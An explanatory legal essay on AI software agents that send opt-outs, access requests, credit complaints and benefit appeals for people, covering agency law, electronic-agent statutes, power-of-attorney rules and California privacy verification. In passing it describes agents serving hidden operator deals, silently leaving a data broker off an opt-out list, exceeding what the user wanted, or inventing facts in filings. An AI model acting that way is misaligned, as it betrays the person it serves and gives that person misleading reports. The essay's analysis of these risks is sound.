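# When software agents exercise a person's legal rights on their behalf

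## What does it mean for software to exercise someone's legal rights?

Many legal rights take effect only when the person who holds them asks. A customer can tell a company to stop selling their personal data, a borrower can dispute an entry in a credit report, and a claimant can appeal when a public body refuses a benefit. Each of them sends a filing, which here means a request, complaint, appeal or instruction to an organization that has some legal duty to deal with it. People now use AI software to write these filings, and public bodies and courts already receive them. Some software can also send the filings, read the answers and reply.

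Three parties take part. The principal is the person whose right it is. The operator is the company or person that provides and runs the software. The receiving institution is the business, agency, ombudsman or court that receives the filing. The software agent is an AI system that acts for the principal, and the law has so far been fairly firm that it does not count as a fourth party.

Software agents differ in how much they leave to the principal. Some only draft a letter, which she reads, corrects and sends. Others fill in the institution's form and wait for her to submit it. Some file on a standing instruction, such as "keep my data off people-search sites", and she sees the individual filings afterwards or never. The most autonomous also answer the institution's questions, accept or reject its offers, and appeal. By sending a letter herself, she plainly approves its text, but if she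 only gave a standing instruction, somebody must work out whether a particular filing falls within the purpose she approved. Her mandate is what she has authorized: which acts, toward whom, within what limits and for how long.

### Ana's four filings

Ana, a hypothetical California resident, pays an operator a monthly fee for a software agent that can use her email account. In one month, the agent sends four filings in her name. The first is an opt-out telling an online shop to stop selling her personal data. The second is an access request asking the same shop for a copy of all the data it holds about her. The third is a complaint to a credit bureau, a company that compiles credit reports, about a debt that is not hers. She could also send this complaint through the federal consumer finance regulator. The fourth is an appeal against a state agency's decision to cut a benefit.

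| Filing | Cost if it is wrong | Can Ana undo it? | Must the institution know who she is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | She loses some tailored offers; the shop loses a little revenue | Yes, by opting back in | Hardly; it must find the right account or browser |
| Access request | A stranger may receive her address, purchases and messages | No; nobody can recall a disclosure | Yes, and it must know where to send the copy |
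| Credit report complaint | Staff waste time; a false statement stands in her name; a true entry may disappear | Mostly, by correcting or withdrawing it | Yes, to match it to one person's file |
| Benefit appeal | A damaging statement enters the record, or she uses up her only appeal | Sometimes; a deadline or a final ruling may prevent it | Yes; the decision concerns one person's entitlement |

The main risk depends on which right the software is exercising. An access request could come from an impostor, such as a former partner who knows Ana's email password and wants to learn her new address. Few strangers would want to appeal Ana's benefit decision, so the more likely problem there is a genuine appeal in which the software has invented a fact about her income.

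### Agency law with a human helper

Agency law determines when one person's act counts as another's. It developed around human helpers, so suppose first that Ana has no software and asks a friend, Tomás, to handle her four filings.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other agrees. Lawyers call the person who acts an agent, but "representative" is less confusing when the discussion also involves software agents.

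Legal agency depends more on control than on payment. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a commercial sponsor had given $8,000 to the person who ran a website. The judges found no agency between them because the sponsor had no right to control what appeared on the site. By the same reasoning, Ana's monthly fee does not by itself make the operator her representative. The operator must have agreed to act for her and under her direction.

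Actual authority is power that the principal really gave. When he acts, a representative must reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do so. Suppose Ana tells Tomás to stop a shop from selling her data. He sends the opt-out and includes her email address so that the shop can find her account. She never mentioned the address, but he needs it to do the job, so he has implied authority to share it, which is part of actual authority. If he also closes her account, he exceeds his authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the consequences with an example about overnight mail, in which a representative who spends $150 despite a $100 limit may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

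Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. Suppose Ana writes to the benefits agency that Tomás is handling her appeal. A week later she privately tells him to stop, but he withdraws the appeal anyway. His actual authority ended when he got her message, but his apparent authority continued because the agency still had her letter and no reason to doubt it. Ana may therefore be bound by the withdrawal. If Tomás had simply told the agency that he represented her, its belief would not have come from anything Ana said or did, and she could disown the withdrawal.

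In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott also discusses, giving a man an email address on a company's domain was not enough to make the company liable for his purchase. He used the address to buy old railcars as scrap, and when his check for $115,757.36 bounced, the seller sued the company and lost. The address showed that the company had some connection with him, but not what he could do in its name. Access to Ana's inbox is similarly weak evidence, since it links the sender to Ana without showing what she allowed.

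By contrast, a person can be bound when a representative exceeds secret limits. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's representative hired singers on the usual terms, despite private instructions to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue. The court held the company liable because the singers could not have guessed at a restriction unheard of in their trade. If Ana tells an institution to deal with her representative, the institution is in the singers' position regarding any limits she has told only the representative.

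Ratification is approval after the fact. Suppose Tomás sends the complaint to the credit bureau without asking Ana. She later reads it and writes to the bureau that she stands by it. If she knew the material facts, her approval generally gives the complaint the same effect as if she had authorized it from the start. But ratification can come too late. In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the US Supreme Court dismissed a petition that the commission had filed without the Solicitor General's approval, because that approval came only after the 90-day limit for filing had run out. An appeal that Ana ratifies after her own deadline could fail for the same reason.

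### Why a program is an instrument

If software takes Tomás's place, the doctrines do not simply carry over, because agency law reserves the roles of principal and representative for persons, meaning anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. A corporation qualifies, and a minor can be a representative, but a program can fill neither role. DeMott, who served as reporter (lead drafter) for the Restatement, classes a program with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine, as an instrumentality of the person who uses it. Agency also requires the representative's consent, which a program cannot give.

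This classification is harsher on Ana than it may look. An employer can sometimes escape liability for what an employee did on a "frolic of his own", outside the job. DeMott rejects the comparison for software. If a program malfunctions, even in a way neither its designer nor its user foresaw, agency law treats the user as if her fax machine had malfunctioned. If Tomás oversteps, Ana can reply that she never authorized him to do so and never told the institution that she had. She can't make quite the same reply about her own tool, because no second person was acting on her authority.

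The same rule applies to companies. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how Air Canada denied liability for information its online chatbot had given. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the airline responsible.

So the filing counts as someone's own act, and whose act it is depends on who runs the software. If Ana runs it on her laptop, the filing is hers, and the institution has to check only her identity. If the operator runs it on its own servers for thousands of customers, the software looks more like the operator's tool. Because the operator is a legal person, agency law applies between it and Ana. The operator files as her representative and needs her actual authority, her apparent authority or her later ratification, so the institution has to check authorization as well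 as identity. California privacy law has a category for such firms, the authorized agent, and the traditional proof of authority is a power of attorney, a signed document authorizing someone to act. Ana's subscription, in which the operator's software works through her own email account, lies somewhere between these two cases, and the message itself may not show which arrangement produced it.

### The rules on electronic agents

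American lawmakers adopted the instrument view well before modern AI existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for state legislatures. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer.

Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or to respond "without review or action by an individual". A drafting tool whose letter Ana checks and sends herself falls outside this definition, so it needs no special rule. In their official comment, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool and made its user responsible because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They also foresaw that learning software might one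 day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A contract needs intention, and the drafters said this comes from programming and using the machine. On their account, the intention dates from the earlier moment when somebody set the machine running.

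Section 10 deals with mistakes. Suppose Ana ticks the wrong box on an institution's automated form, and the form gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. If the section covers the transaction, she can avoid the effect of the error by promptly reporting it and returning or destroying whatever she received, provided she has taken no benefit from it. She has less protection if her software agent ticks the box, because this rule covers only an error "made by the individual". The general law of mistake governs the agent's error, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure, such as a confirming phone call, and the institution skipped it when it would have caught the problem. The drafters also noted that some benefits cannot be handed back, such as information, which is what the access request would give Ana.

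The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2015) similarly bars anyone from denying legal effect to a contract or other record relating to a transaction solely because an electronic agent helped to create or deliver it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the meaning of that phrase to other law.

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has since extended the framework to AI in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which was adopted in July 2024 and has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the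 system, who controls its operating parameters and who benefits from the action. For Ana's subscription, these factors point to different people, because she gets the benefit but the operator controls most of the parameters.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens the result. The other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that she did not expect it. Under a similar rule for appeals, an agency that received forty pages of supporting evidence from Ana, then a withdrawal two minutes later, could not safely assume that she meant to withdraw.

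### From contracts to requests and appeals

None of Ana's four filings makes a contract, so section 14 does not cover them. The attribution rule in section 9 of the uniform act is broader. It attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, and the drafters counted the acts of her human representative or electronic agent as hers. But the rule applies only to records relating to a "transaction", which means dealings between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs, so it does not cover unilateral acts.

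An opt-out is unilateral in that Ana alone decides on it and the shop's agreement is irrelevant, but the better reading probably includes it, along with the access request and the complaint. She addresses the opt-out to the shop in the course of consumer dealings, and the shop must do something in response. It does not look much like the drafters' examples of unilateral acts, which were wills, trusts and health care directives that a person executes without involving anybody else. Both sides must also have agreed to deal electronically. Circumstances can show such agreement, and offering an online privacy form is nearly enough to show the shop's.

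UNCITRAL's text is narrower, covering notices, demands and the exercise of rights under a contract, and even starting a dispute process that the contract provides for. A complaint that Ana's software sends under her credit card agreement could qualify, but an access request under a statute could not. UNCITRAL suggests in its guide, however, that states may draw on the same principles outside contract law.

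The appeal is the hardest case. The uniform act mentions governmental affairs, but its optional section 18 lets each state agency decide how far it will accept electronic filings. An agency that accepts them may also set criteria for any third party that a filer uses "to facilitate the process". The drafters probably had electronic filing services in mind, but the wording can also cover an operator, so an agency in a state that has adopted the section could plausibly set conditions for operators. E-SIGN helps Ana less because its definition of a transaction covers business, consumer and commercial affairs but omits governmental ones. It also excludes court pleadings and preserves agencies' power to require filings in a particular format.

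The law also does not let people delegate some acts. If a representative performs one of these acts for a person, the American Law Institute states, it does not count as that person's own. Sworn statements are the most likely example among Ana's papers. The uniform act allows an electronic affidavit, but in the drafters' illustration a court clerk still administers the oath to a person in the same room. Software can prepare Ana's statement, but she has to swear to it herself.

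Even where attribution applies, someone has to prove it. Under section 9, a party may show in any manner that a record was a person's act, including by showing the strength of a security procedure, which can range from a phone call to public-key cryptography. The contract rules stop an institution from dismissing Ana's filing merely because a machine sent it, but they provide no particular way to verify that the machine was acting for Ana.

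### Where the human model fits badly

Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, have asked what is lost when software replaces a human representative. Much of agency law relies on threatening the representative with penalties. A representative who exceeds his authority can owe money to the principal, and also to the third party, because the law presumes that he warranted his authority. In bad cases he faces criminal penalties. These threats are a large part of why a third party can deal with a stranger's representative without investigating him. A program has no assets and cannot go to prison, so the threats have no effect unless the law applies them to the operator or the user.

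Their "errant tool" problem arises when software goes beyond what the user wanted, as when a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. The "bad tool" problem arises when the user deliberately misuses the software. Both have fairly obvious counterparts in filings. Their other two problems, loyalty and disclosure, need some adapting to apply there.

A human representative must act only for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai imagine a software agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450 because its operator has a deal with that seller. The user, who set a limit of $500, is satisfied and never learns of the cheaper offer. They argue that the design of current systems makes this easy, because an operator can add instructions that the user does not see and that take priority over hers. In Ana's case, an operator with commercial ties to a data broker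 could leave that broker off the list of opt-outs. Ana would get a report that forty filings had been sent and have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

Disclosure raises a different problem in filings than in commerce. Riedl and Desai worry about the hidden principal. For example, a restaurant that takes a booking from a bot cannot tell whether a real diner is behind it. Ana's name is on all her filings, but the institution cannot see the operator, who may be the only one able to explain why the same paragraph has arrived under six hundred names.

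The two writers are fairly relaxed about errant tools in online shopping, and they have a point, because sellers require logins and payment details before a sale and a bank can reverse a bad purchase. Legal requests lack these safeguards. No bank guarantees an access request, and a chargeback does not retrieve a file that the shop has already sent to the wrong person. The writers propose that developers train models in loyalty and disclosure, as they now train them in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. That might improve the average filing, but it would not help a benefits clerk, who cannot tell how the software behind a letter was trained. South and colleagues state more directly what the clerk would need to verify: that the sender is an AI system, that it acts for a specific human, and that this human has given it permission for this act.

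One could object that all this counts against the instrument view, because if the law let software be a representative, Ana would at least have the defense that it had exceeded its authority. But Ana, not the institution, chose the software, and if she could keep its good results and disown its bad ones, soon nobody would be willing to deal with it. The objection is also somewhat weaker once one separates attribution from liability, as UNCITRAL does. Treating the filing as Ana's does not decide who pays for the damage, and she may still have a claim against the operator.

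### Wrongful acceptance and wrongful refusal

A receiving institution usually sees a name, some text and a return address. It can commit wrongful acceptance, by acting on a filing that the principal never authorized, or wrongful refusal, by turning away a filing from a person entitled to be heard, for example because the filing looks machine-made.

How the shop should weigh wrongful acceptance against wrongful refusal depends on the filing. Let *p* be the probability that nobody authorized the filing, *A* the harm from wrongful acceptance and *R* the harm from wrongful refusal. Accepting has an expected harm of *pA* and refusing an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R*, so accepting is better when *p* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). If *A* is nine times *R* for the access request, the shop should comply only when *p* is under 10 percent. If *R* is nine times *A* for the opt-out, the shop should comply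 unless it is more than 90 percent sure that the filing is unauthorized. These figures are invented, but the threshold is lower for the access request because Ana can reverse an opt-out but not a disclosure.

Institutions can also ask for more proof, which lowers *p* for the filings that pass. But the effort of finding a document or answering a call leads some people with good claims to give up, which from Ana's side is hard to distinguish from a refusal.

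The institution also doesn't bear the harm from both kinds of mistake equally. If the shop sends Ana's file to a stranger, it may face a lawsuit. If it wrongly rejects her opt-out, she bears the loss and the shop goes on selling her data. The shop therefore has an incentive to be suspicious of opt-outs, the requests that least warrant suspicion. With the benefit appeal, either mistake can do serious harm, since a false statement can damage her claim and a refused appeal can leave her without income. But the agency, unlike many businesses, already has Ana's file and a way to reach her, so when it doubts an appeal it can ask her before the deadline passes.

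## What can power-of-attorney law teach about proof and refusal?

When a stranger hands a bank clerk a power of attorney, the clerk faces much the same choice as the shop that receives Ana's access request. Accepting a forged document may let the stranger empty a customer's account, while refusing a genuine one may leave a customer who is too ill to visit the branch unable to pay her bills. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, sets out what the clerk may ask for, how soon he must answer and who bears the loss if the document is invalid. The Act does not govern Ana's filings, because California has its own statute, but it shows how one set of rules can try to deter both wrongful acceptance and wrongful refusal.

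### How a power of attorney begins and ends

If Ana decides to put Tomás's authority in writing, she must sign a paper or electronic record that lets him act in her place. She can sign by hand or electronically. Tomás doesn't have to sign anything, because he accepts the role by starting to act. The representative can be any individual or legal entity, so Ana could name her operator instead of Tomás, but not the operator's software, which is neither.

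The document is valid without a notary, but if Ana acknowledges her signature before one, the law presumes that the signature is genuine. The Act's main rules on reliance and refusal also apply only to acknowledged documents, so an institution that refuses an unacknowledged one faces no penalty under those rules.

Tomás's authority takes effect as soon as Ana signs, unless the document names a later date or event, such as Ana losing the capacity to manage her affairs. At common law, a representative's authority ended when the principal lost that capacity, often when she needed him most. Under the Act, the authority continues unless the document provides otherwise. It ends when Ana dies or revokes it, when its purpose is accomplished, on any end date the document states, or when Tomás dies, resigns or loses capacity and Ana has named no successor. The document's age alone does not end the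 authority, and a new power of attorney does not cancel an old one unless the new one expressly says so. A clerk holding a ten-year-old document therefore cannot tell by reading it whether it is still in force.

### Why institutions turned valid documents away

Before the commissioners drafted the Act, an editorial board surveyed lawyers across the country and received 371 replies. Whitton, the Act's lead drafter, reports in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2007) that 63 percent of respondents occasionally had trouble getting third parties to accept a representative's authority, and another 17 percent frequently did. The survey counted lawyers rather than refused documents, so it gives no refusal rate, but it shows that most respondents had met the problem themselves.

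Few of these disputes reached a court. Practitioners told Whitton that if the client was still competent, it was faster and cheaper to have her sign the institution's own form. If she was not, they usually sought a guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage her affairs. People sign powers of attorney largely to avoid that procedure, so an institution could defeat the document's purpose by refusing to accept it.

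Institutions also had good reason to be wary of powers of attorney. In *Estate of Davis v. Citicorp Savings* (1994), a nephew used a forged power of attorney to withdraw everything his aunt had in the bank. The bank relied on an Illinois statute that protected anyone who relied in good faith on a copy of "the agency". The court held that an agency must exist before anyone can rely on it, so the statute did not cover the forged document, and the bank lost. Illinois later extended the protection to reliance on a document "purporting to establish an agency".

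A principal could try to prevent refusals by signing every institution's form in advance. Whitton thinks this won't work as a general solution, because people move, banks merge, and a bank's form will not cover tasks such as pursuing a legal claim. Ana would have the same trouble using software to send opt-outs to several hundred data brokers if each broker insisted on its own form.

### What the representative may do

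Ana can give Tomás general authority just by initialing the Act's optional form. It lists thirteen subjects, including taxes, government benefits, and claims and litigation, and she can initial the ones she chooses or a single line for all of them. Authority over claims lets him bring a claim before a court or agency, admit facts, settle and seek an appeal. Authority over benefits lets him apply for a benefit or discontinue it. Either also lets him read messages meant for her and send messages on her behalf in connection with that subject.

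Section 201 excludes certain powers from any general grant, so Tomás has them only if the document expressly grants them. They include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing who will receive an account or insurance policy at her death, and passing his authority on to someone else. On the form, each has its own line to initial, below a warning that these acts could significantly reduce her property or change who gets it when she dies. Separate initials make it less likely that she will authorize one by accident. Even if she lets him make gifts, he cannot give her property to himself without further permission, because he is not her spouse, ancestor or descendant.

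The list protects property and inheritance, the drafters' main concern, much more than it protects legal rights. Tomás needs express permission to give away $50 of Ana's money, but he can settle a dispute worth years of benefits with only general authority over claims.

Under Section 114, he must do what he knows Ana reasonably expects or, if he does not know, what is in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and within the scope of the document, and she cannot waive any of these duties. Unless she provides otherwise, he must also be loyal to her, avoid conflicts of interest, take ordinary care and keep records of what he does for her. If he breaches a duty, he must make good the loss to her property. She can excuse him from liability in advance, but not for dishonesty, an improper motive or reckless indifference to her interests. An operator that held such a power could not use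 its terms of service to escape liability for those wrongs.

These duties matter because checking a document does not reveal how the representative will use it. According to Whitton, financial abuse is hard to detect because the representative usually has actual authority for the transaction. In one of her examples, a mother authorizes her son to make gifts, expecting him to treat all the grandchildren equally, but after she loses capacity he favors his own children. A clerk checking the document would find nothing wrong. Proof of authority therefore protects Ana fairly well against strangers, but much less well against an operator that misuses real authority.

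### Who loses if the document is bad

Section 119 addresses the problem in *Davis*. An institution that accepts an acknowledged power of attorney in good faith, without actual knowledge of a defect, may assume that the document is genuine and in force and that the representative is acting properly. "Acknowledged" here means only that a notary has purportedly verified the signature, so the institution keeps its protection even if the notarization had a hidden flaw.

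The institution may ask for certain papers and rely on them without investigating. It can ask Tomás to certify facts under penalty of perjury, for example that to his knowledge Ana is alive and has not revoked his authority. It can also ask for an English translation and, if it gives its reason in writing, a lawyer's opinion on a point of law. Ana pays for the translation or opinion unless the institution asks for it more than seven business days after receiving the document.

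The table shows who bears the loss, at least initially, when an institution acted in good faith and did not know of the problem. The principal may still have a claim against the wrongdoer.

| Problem | Acknowledged document | Unacknowledged document |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forged the principal's signature | Principal | Usually the institution, under ordinary agency law |
| The authority had ended, for example because she revoked it | Principal or her heirs | Principal or her heirs |
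| The representative exceeded his authority | Principal | Depends on whether he had apparent authority |

An institution loses this protection if it knew the authority had ended, as it would if a clerk had read an end date on the document.

Forgery is the most troubling of these cases. Ordinary agency law would not hold Ana to a stranger's forgery, but section 119 lets an institution act against her on a document she has never seen. Whitton defends putting this risk on the principal, arguing in part that a representative can abuse a valid document as easily as an invalid one. This is not very convincing, because a person who signed a valid document at least chose the representative who abused it. Whitton argues more persuasively that institutions will accept documents more readily if they do not bear the risk, and that it is then fairer to penalize them for refusing. The protection is also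 a selling point. Langan (2023), in *Summary of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, told Vermont's legislators that financial institutions would appreciate the "broad liability shield".

### Deadlines and penalties for refusing

In return for this protection, section 120 requires the institution to accept an acknowledged power of attorney, or ask for a certification, translation or legal opinion, within seven business days of receiving it. If the institution asks for any of these, it must accept the power of attorney within five business days of receiving what it requested. It may not demand a different form for authority that the document already grants.

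The Act also lists good reasons to refuse. An institution may do so if it would not have to deal with the principal herself in the same circumstances, if the transaction would conflict with federal law, or if it knows that the representative's authority has ended. It may refuse if the representative does not supply the papers it asked for, or if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or does not cover the request. It may refuse even a valid document if it has reported to adult protective services that the representative may be abusing the principal, or knows that someone else has made such a report. If it refuses without one of these reasons, a court can order it to accept the document and to pay reasonable legal fees and costs.

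States differ in which refusals they penalize and how. Utah Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* (2026) applies the seven-day deadline to acknowledged documents generally, while the New Mexico Statutes' section of the same name (2024) penalizes only the refusal of documents on the statutory form. The Texas Estates Code accompanies its *Grounds for Refusing Acceptance* with sections that require a written statement of refusal and let people sue over a refusal. When Whitton wrote, Alaska had a $1,000 civil penalty and Indiana allowed triple damages. California, one of twelve states that then treated unreasonable refusal as unlawful, allowed the recovery of attorney's fees.

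These penalties do not apply to a clerk who refuses a document because he or she honestly but mistakenly thinks it is invalid, since the Act defines good faith as "honesty in fact". A clerk who says only that the bank never accepts such documents has no such excuse. The drafters expected clear protection and a clear list of reasons to reduce arbitrary refusals. The survey cannot show whether they were right, because the board carried it out before the Act existed.

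### Public bodies that insist on their own forms

The Act does not cover powers of attorney on government forms. Its drafters hoped to reduce the need for these forms by including, in each grant of general authority, the power to file documents and communicate with public bodies. The US Social Security Administration, which pays federal retirement and disability benefits, has kept its own procedure.

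The Social Security Administration's *Appointment of a Representative* (2026) instructs staff to accept new appointments only on the current version of Form SSA-1696. The representative must first register with the agency, and both the representative and the claimant must sign the form. The claimant specifies which cases the representative will handle. In the agency's example, Peggy appoints James for an appeal about one benefit and later claims another. Staff may discuss only the appeal with James, because they must not assume that she appointed him for both. If the form is unclear, they ask the claimant. After recording an appointment, the agency sends the claimant a copy of the acknowledgment, so she can object if she did not agree to the appointment.

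*Appointing a Representative* (2024), part of the Social Security Administration's hearings manual, requires a claimant who hires a law firm to name an individual there as the representative, not the firm itself. If the form names only the firm, staff destroy it and notify the claimant. The individual may still have the agency pay the fee directly to the firm. Taxpayers also appoint individuals to represent them when they use the Internal Revenue Service's Form 2848, and those individuals must be eligible to practice before the tax agency, as lawyers and accountants are.

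Under the Act, general authority over taxes includes signing any power of attorney that the tax authority requires, so state law would allow Tomás to sign Form 2848 for Ana. A general power of attorney would not let him sign Form SSA-1696 for her, because the Social Security Administration generally accepts only the signature of the claimant, a parent or a legal guardian.

Federal rules on benefit payments are also strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) explains that the Treasury does not let the holder of a general power of attorney cash recurring benefit checks, partly because it considers general powers easier to abuse. If a beneficiary cannot manage her money, the Social Security Administration appoints a payee to receive it for her. The payee can be a person or an organization, although an organization cannot argue her appeal.

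Official forms have some advantages over the Act's general document. They define the scope of the appointment in each case, and they give the agency a known individual whom it can hold to its rules. But an agency that requires its own form may refuse a valid power of attorney, and by then the claimant may be too ill to sign another form.

### Ana's four filings

Suppose Ana has named her operator in an acknowledged power of attorney and rules like the Act's apply. None of the thirteen subjects mentions privacy, so she would be wise to describe the opt-out and the access request in the space for special instructions. The shop would then have seven business days to accept the document or ask for more. For the opt-out, a notarized document is far more proof than the risk justifies, because she can easily reverse a mistake. California's privacy rules give powers of attorney a separate role in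 such requests.

With the access request, by contrast, the Act protects the shop too readily. If Ana's former partner forged a power of attorney, the shop could send him her new address and still be protected under section 119. Disclosures like this can't be undone, so it would make more sense to protect the shop only if it had first notified Ana by some means other than the email account, which he may control.

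General authority over claims probably covers the credit bureau complaint, which disputes a debt. The power of attorney would show that the operator may complain for Ana, but not that the debt belongs to someone else. The operator's duty of care gives it a reason to check the facts before sending the complaint.

A state agency may have its own form for the benefit appeal, which would put the appointment outside the Act. If the appeal were before the Social Security Administration, Ana could not appoint the operator. She could appoint a registered individual who worked for the operator, or file the appeal herself with the software's help. The Social Security Administration requires no appointment for friends and others who only help with tasks such as filing forms. Software that fills in a form for Ana does the same kind of work, though the exemption mentions only individuals.

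### What carries over to software

Express grants would be useful for software agents, but the list of grave acts should change. For filings, it should include withdrawing an appeal, accepting a settlement and having personal data sent to a new address. The Social Security Administration's *Authority of Appointed Representatives and Duties of Designated Associates* (2026) sets similar limits for human helpers. A representative may let an associate prepare appeal forms, but the associate may not decide whether to appeal or make the legal arguments, and the representative remains responsible for what the associate does. Even the representative may not testify in the claimant's place and generally cannot change her address or bank details. An operator could likewise let its software draft freely but ask Ana to confirm each act on the list.

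Power-of-attorney law protects those who rely on accepted proof and penalizes those who refuse it without good reason, and this arrangement also carries over to software agents. If the shop is safe when it accepts a specified kind of proof, it has less reason to reject every filing that looks automated. The arrangement also suits statutory rights well, because the law already requires the shop to respond to Ana herself, so the shop could not claim to be free to ignore her. It still lacks a digital equivalent of the notary's stamp that an institution could check for thousands of filings at little cost.

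The Act's assumptions about the representative are harder to apply to software agents. Tomás can swear that Ana has not revoked his authority, and he risks prosecution if he lies. An employee of the operator could swear that her subscription is still active, but he probably could not swear that she wanted this appeal withdrawn, because he has never spoken to her. Section 114 also judges a representative by what he actually knows of the principal's expectations. If Ana typed into a chat window that she would never settle, it is unclear whether the operator "knows" this when no employee has read it.

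How long the authority lasts is another difficulty. A power of attorney lasts indefinitely by default because Ana may one day be unable to sign another and she chose someone whose judgment she trusts. If Tomás dies, his authority ends, and nobody takes his place unless Ana has provided for a successor. But an operator can replace the model behind its software overnight while her document stays in force, and she may never learn that a different model is making the decisions. Authority for a single case, as on the Social Security form, would limit what the new model could do in her name.

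Requiring a named human, as that form also does, would give the institution someone to question and penalize. But if one employee signs software-written filings for six hundred people, he can be held responsible for every filing without having used his own judgment on any.

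## How do businesses check who sent a privacy request?

California privacy law lets companies as well as individuals make requests on someone else's behalf, and it limits the proof the receiving business may demand. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives residents the right to see, correct and delete the personal data that larger businesses hold about them. They can also tell a business to stop selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising, and to limit its use of sensitive data. Ana's opt-out and access request both rely on this law.

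### Who counts as an authorized agent

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define an authorized agent as "a natural person or a business entity" that a consumer has authorized to act for her. A program is neither, so Ana's software agent cannot be her authorized agent, but the operator of that software can be.

The best-documented example is Permission Slip, an app launched in 2022 by Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. Consumer Reports' *Reflections on Two Years of Operating an Authorized Agent Service* explains that users of the app's paid version authorize the organization to act for them automatically. Consumer Reports is the authorized agent, even though the software sends the requests.

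An authorized agent must take reasonable security precautions and may use the consumer's information only to fulfill or verify her requests or to prevent fraud. An operator that sold Ana's shopping history, or trained a model on it for its own purposes, would break this rule. But if Ana runs the software on her own laptop, she is making the request herself, so no authorized agent owes her these duties.

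The shop can ask the operator for Ana's signed permission, but section 7063, the main rule on authorized agents, does not require agents to disclose that they are agents. An operator that works through its customers' own email accounts could therefore avoid being asked for permission by not disclosing its role.

### What proof a business may ask for

The regulations separate requests that only restrict what a business does with data from requests that could expose, change or destroy it.

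| Request | Proof from the authorized agent | What the business may ask of the consumer | Effect of a power of attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out of sale or sharing | Her signed permission | Only details needed to carry out the request | None needed |
| Limit on the use of sensitive data | Her signed permission | Only details needed to carry out the request | None needed |
| Access, correction or deletion | Proof of her signed permission | To verify her identity, or to confirm directly that she gave permission | The business may not use section 7063 to demand the separate permission, identity check or confirmation |

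A business may refuse an authorized agent's opt-out if the signed permission is missing. An opt-out signal that Ana's browser sends for her needs no such document. The business may also refuse an opt-out that it reasonably and in good faith believes is fraudulent, but it must document that belief and explain it to the sender. The shop cannot reject Ana's opt-out just because the letter seems machine-written.

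For access, correction and deletion requests, the business may contact Ana herself, but it may not make her resubmit the request in her own name. This ban is new, as the text of *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7063* (2025) current in January of that year did not include it. Without the ban, a business could accept authorized agents in principle and still leave all the work to the consumer.

A business may not require a power of attorney, but a consumer who has signed one can avoid repeated confirmation messages. In California, the document must be either notarized or signed by two adult witnesses. The regulations do not specify how this exception fits with the business's general duty to verify identity. The operator must probably still supply enough details for the business to find the right consumer and be confident that she is the person who signed.

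### How certain the business must be

If Ana has no account with the shop and wants to know only what categories of data it holds, the shop needs a "reasonable degree of certainty" about her identity. It might match two details she provides against its records. If she wants the data itself, the shop needs a "reasonably high degree of certainty". The regulations suggest three matching details and a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that the requester is the consumer. If the shop cannot verify her, it must refuse to hand over the data.

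How sure a business must be of the sender's identity before deleting or correcting data depends on the harm a mistake could do. Deleting family photographs may require the higher level of certainty, while deleting a browsing history may need only the lower one. A business checking who sent a correction request must not rely on the disputed information. If Ana says the shop has her address wrong, the shop can't test her identity by asking for the address on file.

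The regulations also limit these checks so they don't obstruct requests. A business must use information it already has, or an outside identity service, before asking for more information. It must delete any new information it collected for the check as soon as practical, apart from records it has to keep. It may not charge for verification, and if it requires a notarized affidavit, it must cover the notary's fee.

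If Ana has a password-protected account, the shop may rely on her usual login, provided it makes her authenticate again before it discloses anything. This is convenient, but it protects Ana least when someone else can get into her email. Her former partner knows her email password, so he can click a confirmation link and perhaps reset her password at the shop. Her software agent can do the same, whether or not Ana wants the request made. The shop must stop and check further if it suspects fraud, but a successful login may not raise suspicion.

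### The Honda order

The agency enforced the distinction between opt-outs and riskier requests in a March 2025 order, *In the Matter of American Honda Motor Co., Inc.*, which settled an investigation of Honda's North American subsidiary. Honda used one web form for several kinds of privacy request. A person who only wanted to stop the sale of her data had to fill in at least eight fields, including her full address, email and phone number, just as she would to request a copy of it. Honda generally needed only two details to find someone in its database.

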